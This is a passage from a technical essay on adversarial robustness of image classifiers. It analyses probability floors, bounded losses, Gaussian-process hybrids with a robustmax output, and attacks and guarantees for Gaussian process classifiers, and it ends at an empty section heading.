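The second term penalises confidence in the leading wrong class. The third penalises any difference between the output probabilities for the clean and altered images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true class has a probability of 0.000001 on the altered image and a wrong class has 0.999, the first two terms add up to 20.7, while the mixed loss is 6.9.

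The two methods are not exact opposites, though, because MART computes the factor 1 − p_y(x) from the clean image, whereas w comes from the altered one. If the network gives the correct class probability 0.9 on the clean image, the factor on MART's third term is only 0.1, even if an attack then completely changes the prediction. The retraining experiment also concerned images that were misclassified before any attack, so it does not show what would happen if training gave less weight to images that were classified correctly until the attack.

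The reason to give less weight is the label noise described earlier, which arises when an attack alters an image so much that its label no longer fits. To reduce this noise, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues trained a second network to tone down the change pixel by pixel (*Calibrated Adversarial Training*, 2021). *Friendly* adversarial training (*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, 2020) can stop PGD as soon as the prediction is wrong. For images the classifier already gets wrong, *A3T* (2022) describes creating altered versions with a lower loss, to reduce these images' effect on the decision boundary.

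These methods keep a milder version of the difficult image, which seems better than using a floor. If PGD stops just after the label flips, the true class may still have a probability of 0.4, and the image gives a strong gradient in a useful direction. With a floor, the attack runs to the end and the resulting image contributes almost no gradient.

Huang and colleagues tested several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network design. The last column of the table shows results for PGD on a logit gap, following Carlini and Wagner.

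| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD on log loss, 20 steps | Robust accuracy, PGD on logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.0 | 52.9 | 50.9 |
| MART | 83.0 | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 85.1 | 52.1 | 50.4 |
| Calibrated, trained on logit-gap attacks | 84.2 | 55.3 | 51.3 |

The methods differ by about three points under the log-loss attack and by less than one and a half under the logit attack. MART is one point ahead of standard training under the first attack and one point behind under the second. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, the lead of MART's best checkpoint over PGD training shrank from 2.3 points under 10-step PGD to 1.2 under their own logit attack, and its clean accuracy was almost five points lower. Changing the weight of flipped inputs seems to matter less than the first papers suggested. A floor might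 well have an effect of about this size, in either direction, which could not be detected reliably with a log-loss attack alone.

A paper by You and Lee replaces the outer loss with an upper bound that grows with the square of the change in the logits, so the training loss has no ceiling. If the attack moves the logits by a distance of 10, the squared term alone is 25. They report better robustness for fast adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks. They also warn that the bound is pessimistic and produces larger gradients than the original loss, and one of their two training schedules gradually returns to the ordinary loss. Their results are some evidence that adversarial training doesn't need a ceiling on the loss, at least when the attacks used in training are weak.

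### Other bounded losses, and the missing experiment

Uniform mixing is a fairly gentle way to bound a loss. A better-known family, generalised cross-entropy, runs from log loss to mean absolute error. One way to write it is

(1 − p^(1−α)) / (1 − α), with 0 ≤ α < 1.

At α = 0 the loss is 1 − p, which is mean absolute error up to a constant factor, and it approaches log loss as α approaches 1. It cannot exceed 1/(1 − α). Its gradient is the log-loss gradient multiplied by p^(1−α), so an example loses weight as soon as p falls below 1. At α = 0.5 and p = 0.45, the weight is 0.67, compared with 0.998 under mixing. In an untrained network with 100 classes, p is about 0.01, so every example has a weight of about 0.1, compared with 0.99 under mixing.

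This difference matters because existing forms of generalised cross-entropy tend to underfit and do poorly on complex datasets, as Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*. Their alternative makes the optimisation convex in the classification margins, and they report better accuracy and calibration, particularly with noisy labels. They do not claim robustness to attacks. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) extends the family to attacks with smoothed adversarial losses. It proves that bringing these losses close to their minimum within a chosen set of classifiers also limits the excess error under attack. That guarantee does not extend to a softmax with ε/K added.

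No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a plain softmax network with uniform mixing and then tests it under strong attacks. Such an experiment may exist under another name, since uniform mixing is a special case of the tables of label errors used in work on noisy labels. A useful experiment would train the same network with several values of ε, including zero, repeat each run, and attack the logits.

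*Output Randomization* (2021) has the closest test of a changed output layer, though it adds random noise to the output instead of a floor. Against a network trained with this noise, PGD on log loss got stuck, while PGD on Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss succeeded more than 99% of the time. Combining the noise with adversarial training removed much of this weakness. The result is weak evidence about what a floor would do, because the noise disturbs gradients in a way that a fixed floor does not. But it shows that judging an output layer by a log-loss attack can greatly overestimate its robustness.

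### Lower bounds on adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the average loss after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. For some data, no classifier can make this risk small. Suppose a dataset has two images with different labels that are close enough for an attacker to turn both into the same third image. The probabilities a classifier gives the two classes for that third image add up to at most 1, so the best it can do is give each class 0.5. The lowest possible risk depends on the loss function.

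| Loss | Largest possible loss | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p (α = 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, α = 0.75 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Log loss | none | 0.69 |
| Log loss with mixing, K = 10, ε = 0.01 | 6.91 | 0.70 |

Every row has the same images and attacker, and assigning each class a probability of 0.5 is optimal in all of them. The risk is lower at the top of the table only because the scoring differs.

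*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) works this out for whole datasets. Each training image x_i gets a number ψ_i between 0 and 1, the probability a classifier can still give its true class under attack. If an attacker could turn several images with different labels into the same image, their ψ values must add up to at most 1. For log loss, minimising the average of −log ψ_i under these constraints gives the lowest risk any classifier can reach. For the other losses in the family, only the function of ψ_i changes. Earlier results of this kind covered only the 0-1 loss, which for a classifier that outputs probabilities is 1 − p.

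The loss rises with α at every value of p. A lower bound computed for a small α therefore also holds for the loss at any larger α, including log loss, but it is looser there.

Log loss with a floor does not fit this ordering. Mixing raises any probability below 1/K and lowers any above it, so the mixed loss is lower than the ordinary log loss on bad mistakes and slightly higher everywhere else. This is why the last row of the table is the highest even though the mixed loss is bounded. The paper's more general theorem still applies, because it requires only that the loss be convex and never increase as the true class's probability rises, and the mixed log loss meets both conditions.

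García Trillos and García Trillos computed the bounds for 60 artificial points in three classes and for 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The bounds rose with the size of the attack and with α. On the artificial data, the bounds levelled off at the loss of a uniform guess once the attacker could make all the classes look alike. For MNIST, the researchers let only two or three classes interact at a time, which saves computation and keeps the bounds valid. Allowing three gave tighter bounds, though the difference was small for small attacks. When the attack was limited by the largest pixel change, the solver failed to converge for log loss at large attack sizes, and they suggest using an intermediate α there. They did not train any networks, so it is unknown how close a real classifier would come to these bounds.

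Under log loss, the optimal classifier never gives a class zero probability, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. When α is below 1, the penalty is finite, so the optimal classifier may give some classes zero probability. Uniform mixing still keeps every output probability positive by adding ε/K, even if the underlying softmax gives a class almost no probability.

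## The robustmax on top of a deep network

In 2017 Bradshaw and colleagues replaced the softmax of an image classifier with a Gaussian process and a robustmax, trained all the parts together and tested the network on adversarial examples. They were mainly interested in the Gaussian process because it can become less confident far from any training data, where a linear layer with a softmax can give very confident answers. They hoped this would make the network resist adversarial examples, or at least be less confident on them. They took the robustmax and its floor from the earlier work by Hensman and colleagues.

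### The hybrid network

The classifier has three stages. A convolutional network turns the image into a short list of numbers, its features. A Gaussian process takes these features as input and gives each class a score, with a mean and a variance. The robustmax then converts the uncertain scores into class probabilities.

For MNIST, the convolutional part had two convolutional layers and a layer of 1,024 units, followed by a layer of 100 units that supplied the features. The ordinary network used for comparison connected the 1,024 units directly to ten logits and a softmax. Bradshaw and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with an extra layer and found that greater depth explained only part of the hybrid's better accuracy on clean images.

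The Gaussian process measured the similarity of two inputs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²)).

Here x and x′ are feature vectors, and the length-scale l sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The scores follow the data close to the training examples. Far from all of them, every similarity is near zero and the scores return to the model's starting assumption, which normally gives every class the same mean and a large variance, so no class has an advantage.

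The Gaussian process measures distance between features, not between the images themselves. If the convolutional part maps a strange image to the same features as an ordinary 7, the Gaussian process gives both images the same scores and uncertainty.

Bradshaw and colleagues summarised the training data with 100 representative points to keep the computation manageable. They trained the hybrid on the objective described earlier, which is the log probability averaged over the uncertainty in the scores, minus a penalty that keeps the Gaussian process close to its starting assumption. With ten classes and β = 0.001, the loss on one example is 0.001 plus 9.1 times the probability that a wrong class has the top score. So β sets how heavily mistakes count relative to the penalty during training.

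On clean MNIST images the hybrid reached 99.3% accuracy, against 99.0% for the ordinary network, and its lead was larger with less training data. On CIFAR-10, a 40-layer hybrid failed to train from random weights. It needed at least 225 passes through the data with a softmax before the switch to the Gaussian process. The resulting hybrid was marginally better than the ordinary network in most comparisons. The attacks on CIFAR-10 used a shallower network, which could be trained from scratch.

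### How gradients pass through the maximum

With fixed scores, a robustmax gives no useful gradient, because a small change to a score has no effect until another class takes the lead. Averaging over uncertain scores, as described earlier, solves this problem. If P is the probability that a given class has the highest score, the average output for that class is

q = (1 − β)P + β(1 − P)/(K − 1).

P varies smoothly with the means and variances of the scores. With two classes and independent Gaussian scores,

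P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where the μs are the means, the s's are the standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose the first class leads by 1 and the square root is also 1. Then P is 0.841, and raising the lead to 1.1 raises P to 0.864. Training can follow that slope back through the Gaussian process into the convolutional layers. If the square root is only 0.1, P is so close to 1 that the slope is practically zero.

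With more classes, one picks a possible value for the class's score, multiplies the probabilities that each other score falls below it, and averages the product over all possible values. This average is a one-dimensional integral, which a computer can approximate well from a few points.

Collecting the terms in P gives

q = β/(K − 1) + (1 − βK/(K − 1))P.

This is uniform mixing applied to P instead of a softmax probability, so it does not change the ranking of the classes, as before. In a trained hybrid, the size of the floor does not affect which class is predicted, on clean or altered images. Any resistance to attack must come from P, and therefore from the network's weights and the Gaussian process.

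The next table shows how the output changes as features move away from the training data. It assumes ten classes, β = 0.001 and independent scores with equal variances. The nine wrong classes share the same mean, and the first column shows how many standard deviations the true class's mean is above theirs. Predictive entropy, −Σ q log q, measures how spread out the probabilities are. Its maximum for ten classes is 2.30, when all the probabilities are equal.

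| Lead of the true class | P | Output q | Log loss | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.673 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 1.08 | 2.09 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The prediction stays correct until the last row, although the classifier's confidence has almost disappeared by then. The floor contributes little to this loss of confidence, because it adds only about 0.01 to the entropy when the Gaussian process is certain. A rise towards 2.3 must therefore come from uncertain scores.

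### One-step attacks

Bradshaw and colleagues first attacked the networks with FGSM. On MNIST, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's as the changes to the images grew larger.

They were cautious about this result because FGSM takes only one step. With an RBF kernel, the step that lowers the true class's probability fastest may lead into empty space instead of towards another class. The altered image then moves down the table above, and the prediction remains correct.

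In a second test, they took the images they had made with FGSM to fool the small ordinary network and showed them to the other networks. The hybrid made fewer errors than the small network and had a better log loss. On both measures it was about level with a deeper ordinary network that reached 99.6% accuracy on clean digits. But the hybrid did worse on these images than on the ones made to fool it, which is a common sign of gradient masking. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without, so the direct attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

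The clearest result in the hybrid's favour was that its predictive entropy rose towards that of a uniform guess as the changes to the borrowed images grew. High entropy therefore tended to give warning of its errors, at least for an attack not designed to keep its confidence high.

The results on CIFAR-10 were similar but weaker. Bradshaw and colleagues left out test images that any of the networks misclassified before the attack, and tried changes as small as one step of the 256-level colour scale. The hybrids had lower error rates and higher entropy than the ordinary network, and the one that learnt β did best. But FGSM worked better against the hybrid than it had on MNIST, and Bradshaw and colleagues described both kinds of network as very fragile. They suggested that the features of CIFAR-10 images form less clearly separated clusters, so a step away from one class more easily ends up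 in another. Images made against one network rarely fooled the other, so the borrowed-image test is not very informative here.

### Searching for the smallest change

Bradshaw and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the closest misclassified image, on 1,000 test images from each dataset.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks on the ordinary network | 0 | 0 |
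| Failed attacks on the hybrid | 381 | 207 |
| Average extra distance needed for the hybrid, where the attack succeeded | 0.529 | 0.071 |
| Pixel scale | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The distances are Euclidean. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the MNIST difference would be about 0.26. For CIFAR-10, Bradshaw and colleagues compared the extra distance to changing about 109 pixels by one colour level each. In one of their examples, a photograph of a deer, the attack moved the image by 0.04 to fool the ordinary network and by 0.08 to fool the hybrid. They found it hard to see any difference between the images.

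The attack's failures cannot show that no adversarial example existed. The attack penalises large changes but does not forbid them. With enough change, an image of a 4 becomes an ordinary image of a 9, which the hybrid almost always classifies as a 9. A misclassified image was therefore available in all 381 cases, but the search did not find it. When the search failed, the program returned a plain grey image.

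One likely reason is the way Bradshaw and colleagues adapted the attack, which normally works on logits. The hybrid has no logits, so they took its output probabilities and calculated the differences between logits that would have produced them in a softmax. These equal the differences between the values of log q, so the floor limits their size. With β = 0.001 and ten classes, the gap between two classes can never exceed 9.1.

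Suppose the true class has almost all of P and the runner-up has one millionth. If a change to the image makes the runner-up ten times more likely, the gap between the values of log P shrinks by 2.3. The gap between the values of log q shrinks by less than 0.1, because nearly all of the runner-up's output comes from the floor. The attack has made progress but gets almost no signal to continue in that direction. An attacker could avoid this by subtracting the floor, as with the softmax, or by attacking the mean scores directly.

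Bradshaw and colleagues warned that they had used the attack's default settings, and that a better version might do more damage. The same caution applies to the distances, because a poor search returns an image farther from the original than necessary. If the search works less well on the hybrid, it exaggerates the hybrid's advantage.

The successful images rarely fooled other networks. Those made against the small ordinary network fooled the hybrid 0.9% of the time, compared with its error rate of 0.7% on clean digits. They fooled the deeper ordinary network only 0.3% of the time, so resistance to these images is not specific to the hybrid. The attack stops as soon as the prediction changes, which leaves each image just across the attacked network's decision boundary and usually not across another network's.

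### Digits from other sources

In a third set of tests, Bradshaw and colleagues took networks trained on MNIST and tested them on three other collections of digits, none altered to cause mistakes. ANOMNIST has 900 digits that one of the researchers drew in a style similar to MNIST's. Semeion has 1,593 digits by 80 writers, with little or no margin around them. SVHN has photographs of house numbers, which the researchers shrank and converted to greyscale.

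Each cell below gives accuracy, then log loss. The paper reports log likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed, so its figures for the small networks on Semeion are −9.609 and −2.841.

| Test set | Small ordinary network | Small hybrid | Deeper ordinary network | Deeper hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0%, 0.039 | 99.3%, 0.038 | 99.6%, 0.021 | 99.4%, 0.040 |
| ANOMNIST | 78.1%, 1.125 | 83.1%, 0.818 | 88.9%, 0.456 | 86.7%, 0.864 |
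| Semeion | 24.9%, 9.609 | 32.0%, 2.841 | 45.0%, 4.836 | 31.7%, 3.458 |
| SVHN | 30.4%, 4.687 | 27.6%, 2.151 | 37.1%, 2.837 | 23.2%, 2.599 |

On the two hard datasets, both hybrids have a much lower log loss than their ordinary counterparts, and Bradshaw and colleagues treated this as evidence that the hybrids extrapolate more cautiously. The hybrids have no similar advantage in accuracy. The small hybrid is more accurate than its counterpart on Semeion but less accurate on SVHN, and the deeper hybrid is less accurate than its counterpart on all four datasets.

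Part of the difference in log loss comes from the probability floor, which limits the hybrid's loss on any single image to 9.1. The small ordinary network's average loss on Semeion was 9.6, so the hybrid's average would have been lower even if it had been wrong about every digit with the greatest possible confidence.

The table allows a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Imagine adding the same floor to the ordinary network after training. It gets 75.1% of the Semeion digits wrong, and each mistake would now cost at most 9.1. On the digits it gets right, the true class has the highest of ten probabilities, so it has at least 0.1 and the loss is at most 2.3. The average could not exceed

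0.751 × 9.1 + 0.249 × 2.3 ≈ 7.4.

A floor alone would therefore have removed at least 2.2 points, or about a third, of the 6.8-point gap between the two networks without changing any predictions.

The Gaussian process also lowered the network's confidence on unfamiliar digits, so scoring doesn't explain all of the remaining gap. On Semeion, a hybrid with 32% accuracy that was always certain of its answer would have had a log loss of about 6.2. The actual loss was 2.8, so the hybrid must have been uncertain on many of these images. On SVHN, the same calculation gives 6.6, against an actual loss of 2.2.

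However, of the four hybrid results on Semeion and SVHN, only the small hybrid's 2.151 on SVHN is better than the 2.3 of a uniform guess.

### Kernel or floor

Bradshaw and colleagues replaced the linear last layer of an ordinary network with a Gaussian process that used an RBF kernel, and the softmax with a robustmax. In their attack experiments, they did not compare networks that differed in only one of these ways, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed.

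They had a suitable network for such a test, a hybrid with a linear kernel and the same robustmax, which they trained in the first MNIST experiments. Its error rate was similar to that of the RBF hybrid, but its log loss was worse, and they used only the RBF kernel from then on. Attacking the linear hybrid too would have shown what the kernel contributed with the floor unchanged. A second control, an RBF hybrid with a softmax, would have shown the effect of the output rule.

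The limited evidence favours the kernel. In a toy problem with two half-moon-shaped classes, the models with linear last layers stayed confident farther from the data than the RBF hybrid did. Bradshaw and colleagues also expected their findings to carry over to an earlier hybrid by Wilson and colleagues (2016), which used a softmax, so they evidently didn't think the floor was essential.

The result spread without these qualifications. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, listed the hybrid among robust architectures. Its short summary described the hybrid as more robust to adversarial examples and repeated the claim that such networks "know when they do not know", but did not mention the untuned attack or the bounded loss.

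### Attacks designed for Gaussian processes

Later researchers attacked Gaussian process classifiers that had no convolutional network underneath. Most of these studies used only two classes and a few hundred or a few thousand training examples. They tested the idea that uncertain scores protect a classifier, but did not retest the hybrid.

The first step was to do without the output layer. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, derived the attacker's gradient from the mean score, which is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points:

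f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x).

For an RBF kernel, the slope with respect to pixel j is

Σ α_i k(x_i, x)(x_ij − x_j) / l².

Each training point adds a term to the gradient. The term lies along the line between that point and the input, and its size depends on how similar the two are. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the attacker has almost no gradient to follow.

The argument for ignoring the variance also implies that uncertainty cannot correct a wrong answer in a two-class problem. The predicted probability crosses 0.5 exactly when the mean score crosses zero, and more variance moves the probability closer to 0.5 but never past it. Uncertainty then helps only if someone uses it to reject suspicious inputs.

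Grosse and colleagues tried a simple version of that defence, rejecting any input whose mean score or variance fell outside the range that covered 95% of normal test inputs. The rule caught most attacks on a spam filter, except Carlini–Wagner attacks. It had mixed results on classifiers that told 1s from 9s, and worked poorly on those that told 3s from 8s or detected malware. Carlini–Wagner examples that minimised Euclidean distance remained effective and hard to detect. These came from attacks on ordinary neural networks, including one that imitated a Gaussian process model.

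None of those attacks tried to look normal. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, added that as a requirement. Their attack looks for the smallest change that satisfies two conditions:

- the classifier gives the wrong class a confidence above 0.95;
- its uncertainty is no higher than it was for the original input.

Against Gaussian process classifiers trained on 750 examples, the attack succeeded every time, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Adding the second condition only raised the average change per pixel from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3s and 8s. Many of the resulting images also fooled Bayesian neural networks, which assign probabilities to their weights, and these networks were often confident in the wrong answer. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such measures of uncertainty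 cannot serve as a defence.

This matters for the hybrid's most encouraging result, the rise in its entropy under FGSM, because FGSM isn't designed to keep entropy low. An attacker who knows the defender is monitoring entropy can search for inputs that also keep it low. It is unknown whether such an attack would succeed as easily against the hybrid, because its Gaussian process works on learnt features, not raw pixels.

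The length-scale explains some of the disagreement between attacks. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, trained two classifiers on each of eight tasks, one with a short length-scale and one with a long one, chosen to give similar accuracy. They tested both on adversarial examples made against other models. The short length-scale generally held up better against large one-step changes such as FGSM's, because the step overshot into a region without data. The long one did better against carefully optimised examples such as Carlini and Wagner's. Changing the length-scale therefore changed which attacks worked, but the classifier was vulnerable either way. Testing with FGSM alone would have wrongly suggested that a short length-scale is a defence.

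The same paper also argues more generally that no attack can fool a classifier that answers only within a fixed distance of a training example and rejects everything else, if that distance is small enough to exclude examples of other classes. A Gaussian process behaves this way only if the similarity between any two training points is zero, and then it learns nothing from one example about another. To generalise, it has to answer farther from the training examples, where adversarial examples may exist with or without a probability floor.

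### Guarantees, and what they say about failed attacks

A failed attack leaves open whether another would succeed, which a proof can settle. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) calculated how many inputs an attacker must change to turn a confident answer into a confident wrong one. They defined confidence relative to the classifier's own scores. The attacker has to move the mean score from the level of the lowest 5% of training points to that of the highest 5%, or the reverse.

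For each pixel, the method finds an upper limit on how far changing that pixel alone could move the score, anywhere in the space of possible images. It then adds up these limits, largest first, until the total reaches the required distance. For zeros and ones at full MNIST resolution, one classifier made no errors on the test digits, and an attacker would have had to change at least 76 pixels. For a spam filter, the method could not guarantee protection against even one changed input.

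Smith and colleagues also encountered the problem that may have affected the attack on the hybrid. They tried a standard attack that picks the pixels with the steepest gradients and sets them to extreme values. It often moved the image so far from the training data that the score returned to its starting value, and the classifier never became confident in the wrong class. When they instead searched for the best value for each chosen pixel, they found adversarial examples that changed only five pixels. They had proved that at least three changes were necessary for that classifier, so the true minimum was between three and five.

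*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) also takes the variance into account. Its algorithm finds the highest and lowest probability the classifier can give to a class for any input within a given distance of a test point. It first calculates bounds on how much the mean and variance can change over this region, and uses them to bound the probability. Then it splits the region in two and repeats the calculation on each part, until the upper and lower bounds nearly meet. In a two-class problem, if the probability of the predicted class stays above 0.5 throughout the region, the region contains no adversarial example.

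They compared the results with a gradient-sign attack from the Grosse group. On two images from a 3-versus-8 task, with changes limited to a few selected pixels, the algorithm found adversarial examples and the gradient attack did not, even when it could change those pixels by their full range. In an artificial problem with two inputs, the gradient at the chosen point led away from the decision boundary, so no step size would have worked. The gradient attack did not have this problem on a spam example where the classifier was almost linear. At least for these classifiers, the gradient attack could fail even when a better search could find adversarial examples.

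Blaas and colleagues also found that robustness depended on the method of approximation. They trained the same kind of classifier with two approximations to the exact calculation, expectation propagation and the simpler Laplace method, and measured the difference between the highest and lowest probability near each of 50 test points. By this measure, expectation propagation was about five times more robust on the artificial data and the 3-versus-8 task. The measure reflects how stable the probabilities are, not whether the answers are correct, but the result makes the approximation another possible cause of robustness, alongside the kernel and the output rule. The hybrid used a third approximation.

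*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of this work, classed the study by Bradshaw and colleagues as a heuristic analysis, meaning one without guarantees. It also tested Gaussian processes that, like the hybrid, summarise their data with representative points. The number of those points had little effect on robustness. More training data generally helped with two of the three methods, though one of these became numerically unstable beyond 2,500 examples.

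*Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) gives an upper limit on the probability that an attack on a Gaussian process classifier succeeds. The kernel matters here too, since the limit depends on it as well as on the size of the change to the input and the nearest training point. Experiments with ImageNet photographs confirmed that changing the kernel's parameters changes the limit. The proof makes a strong simplification for real data by assuming that the predicted mean would be much the same if the training set contained only the nearest point from each class.

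These guarantees do not extend to the hybrid as they stand. They assume a known region of inputs to the Gaussian process, but an attacker on the hybrid changes the image, and the convolutional layers can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features. Extending them would first require a bound on the change in features. Even then, the worst-case computation for the method that Patanè and colleagues describe grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of classes, and the MNIST hybrid had 100 features and ten classes. It would be easier to carry out a stronger attack, which could follow the mean scores instead of the output probabilities, start from many random points as well as from images that fool the ordinary network, and try each wrong class in turn.

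## Fixing the floor or learning it

Bradshaw and colleagues mostly kept β at 0.001. But their smaller CIFAR-10 networks misclassified more than a fifth of the test images, and the researchers doubted that a value meant for one wrong label in a thousand still made sense there. So they trained one hybrid with β = 0.001 and another that learnt β along with its other parameters.

| Network | Test error | Log loss | Loss ceiling |
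|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with softmax | 23.1% | 1.235 | none |
| Hybrid, β = 0.001 | 22.3% | 1.612 | 9.1 |
| Hybrid, β learnt | 22.5% | 1.09 | 5.4 |

The learnt β ended near 0.04, which puts the floor at about 0.0044. The two hybrids differ in accuracy by only 20 of the 10,000 test images, which is too few to distinguish from variation between training runs. The log losses differ much more. With β fixed, the hybrid got more images right than the ordinary network but had a worse log loss, because it was confident about many of its mistakes. Learning β gave the best log loss of the three.

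The hybrid with the learnt β also held up best under FGSM. The floor cannot have caused this directly, because it changes neither a trained hybrid's predictions nor the direction of the attack's step. Any real difference must come from what the network learnt during training, but with only one network of each kind, the result could be chance. The Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 was run only against the hybrid with the learnt β, so there is no comparison under a stronger attack.

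### The price of an error

The training objective shows how β can affect what a network learns. If P is the probability that the true class has the highest score, the loss on each example is

−log(1 − β) + c·(1 − P), where c = log((1 − β)(K − 1)/β).

Only the second term depends on the example. It adds a penalty c for an error. With ten classes, c is 9.1 at β = 0.001 and 5.4 at β = 0.04.

Training minimizes the sum of this loss and a penalty for moving the Gaussian process away from its prior, the assumption it starts from. Suppose that changing the score functions to fit one misclassified image would add 7 to the penalty. At β = 0.001, the change reduces the loss by 9.1, so training makes it. At β = 0.04, it reduces the loss by only 5.4, so training keeps the smoother functions and leaves the image misclassified.

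In this respect β acts like a temperature. If a set of score functions gets e training examples wrong, exact Bayesian inference gives it a posterior probability proportional to

prior probability × exp(−c·e).

In physics, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. Here the number of errors corresponds to the energy, and 1/c corresponds to the temperature. As β increases from 0.001 to 0.04, 1/c rises from 0.11 to 0.19. At β = 0.9, the value for a uniform guess over ten classes, c is zero and the data have no influence.

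Raising 1/c makes training errors count for less, so the posterior keeps a wider range of score functions. The classifier's confidence then falls wherever those functions disagree. The softmax temperature T is a different quantity, which divides the logits of a single prediction.

### What a learnt β measures

Bradshaw and colleagues give no formula for the learnt β, but one follows from their objective. Hold the Gaussian process fixed and let P̄ be the average of P over the training examples. The penalty doesn't contain β, so the best β is the one that minimises the average loss, or equivalently maximises

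P̄·log(1 − β) + (1 − P̄)·log(β/(K − 1)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives P̄/(1 − β) = (1 − P̄)/β, and therefore

β = 1 − P̄.

The best β is the probability that a wrong class has the highest score, averaged over the training data. It is a kind of training error rate in which an uncertain example counts as a fraction of an error.

If β had settled by the end of training, its value of 0.04 implies that the hybrid's expected error on its training images was about 4%. Its test error was 22.5%. The paper does not report the training error, so the 4% can't be checked, but the gap is too large for an unsettled β to matter much. The learnt β therefore describes how well the network fitted its training images.

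A simpler classifier shows what the difference costs. Suppose it gives probability 1 − β to its top class on every image, divides β equally among the other nine, and is wrong 22.5% of the time. Its average log loss is

0.775 × (−log(1 − β)) + 0.225 × log(9/β).

| β | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.05 |
| 0.04 | 1.25 |
| 0.225 | 1.03 |

The last row uses the test error as β, which gives the lowest loss possible for the simple classifier. That loss is 1.03, lower than the hybrid's 1.09, even though the simple classifier is equally confident about every image. Setting β this way uses the test labels, but a few thousand held-out images would give nearly the same value. The hybrid's varying confidence did help, since its loss with β = 0.04 was 1.09, compared with 1.25 for the simple classifier, but choosing β well for the simple classifier would have reduced the loss more.

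In the table, raising β from 0.001 to 0.04 lowers the simple classifier's loss by 0.80 without changing any predictions. The smaller penalty for mistakes could therefore account for all of the 0.52 improvement between the two hybrids, from 1.612 to 1.09. I would not take the lower log loss as evidence that learning β made the network's confidence a better indicator of when it was wrong.

The higher floor slightly increases the loss on easy images. On 1,000 test images that both networks classified correctly, the log loss was 0.05 for the hybrid with the learnt β and 0.02 for the ordinary network. No prediction can have a log loss below 0.041 when β is 0.04, so the floor accounts for most of the hybrid's loss on these images.

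Learning β on the training data can also give a value that is too low or too high. If a flexible network memorises its training set, 1 − P̄ approaches zero, and so does the floor. Five expected errors in 50,000 images would give β = 0.0001 and limit the loss to 11.4, however badly the network did on new images. On a ten-class problem, a classifier that has learnt nothing has P = 0.1 everywhere. The best β is then 0.9, which gives right and wrong predictions the same loss, so training does not push the Gaussian process away from its prior. A learnt β close to 0.9 is therefore a sign that the fit has failed.

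### By hand, by grid or by gradient

The value 0.001 has spread mostly by convention. Hensman and colleagues fixed it in *MCMC for Variationally Sparse Gaussian Processes* without giving a reason, and noted that one could infer it instead. GPflow uses the same number as its default. The library supports learning the parameter, with a prior distribution and a transformation that keeps the value between 0 and 1, but marks it as not trainable. In the documentation's example, β is still 0.001 after fitting.

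That example has 100 points in three classes, and every label is the class with the highest score, so a β of 0.001 does no harm. Someone with messier data has to know that the setting exists and switch it on. The ceiling on the loss also changes with the number of classes. For the same β, it is 7.6 with three classes and 9.1 with ten.

For uniform mixing, the University of Edinburgh notes suggest setting ε by hand (to 0.01, say), trying a grid of values, or learning ε by gradient steps. The newer version recommends spacing the grid evenly on a log scale when it's unclear how small ε should be. Log spacing suits a floor because each tenfold step in ε moves the loss ceiling by the same 2.3.

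A grid search over ε needs one training run per value and a way to choose the best one. Training loss favours a tiny ε if the network fits its training labels closely. Held-out accuracy can detect better weights but not whether the floor itself is the right size, while held-out log loss is sensitive to both.

Gradient steps avoid the repeated runs. Since ε has to stay between 0 and 1 and most optimisers expect a number without limits, the Edinburgh notes optimise

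b = log(ε/(1 − ε)).

They leave the gradient to the reader. Using the weight w from earlier, the probability that a label is genuine, the gradient of one example's log probability with respect to b works out as

(1 − w) − ε.

Each example therefore moves ε towards the probability that its label is random, and these effects balance when ε equals the average of 1 − w. This condition is the counterpart of β = 1 − P̄ and has the same weakness. An example raises ε only if the softmax gives its label a probability below 1/K. Once a ten-class network gives every training label a probability above 0.1, every example lowers ε, and the floor keeps shrinking as long as training continues.

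In *Label-Noise Robust Logistic Regression and Its Applications*, Bootkrajang and Kabán learn a set of label-flipping probabilities instead of a single ε. Their multiplicative updates scale each probability by a positive factor, so positive probabilities stay positive without a transformation like b. They also prove that their procedure converges.

### Fitting on held-out data

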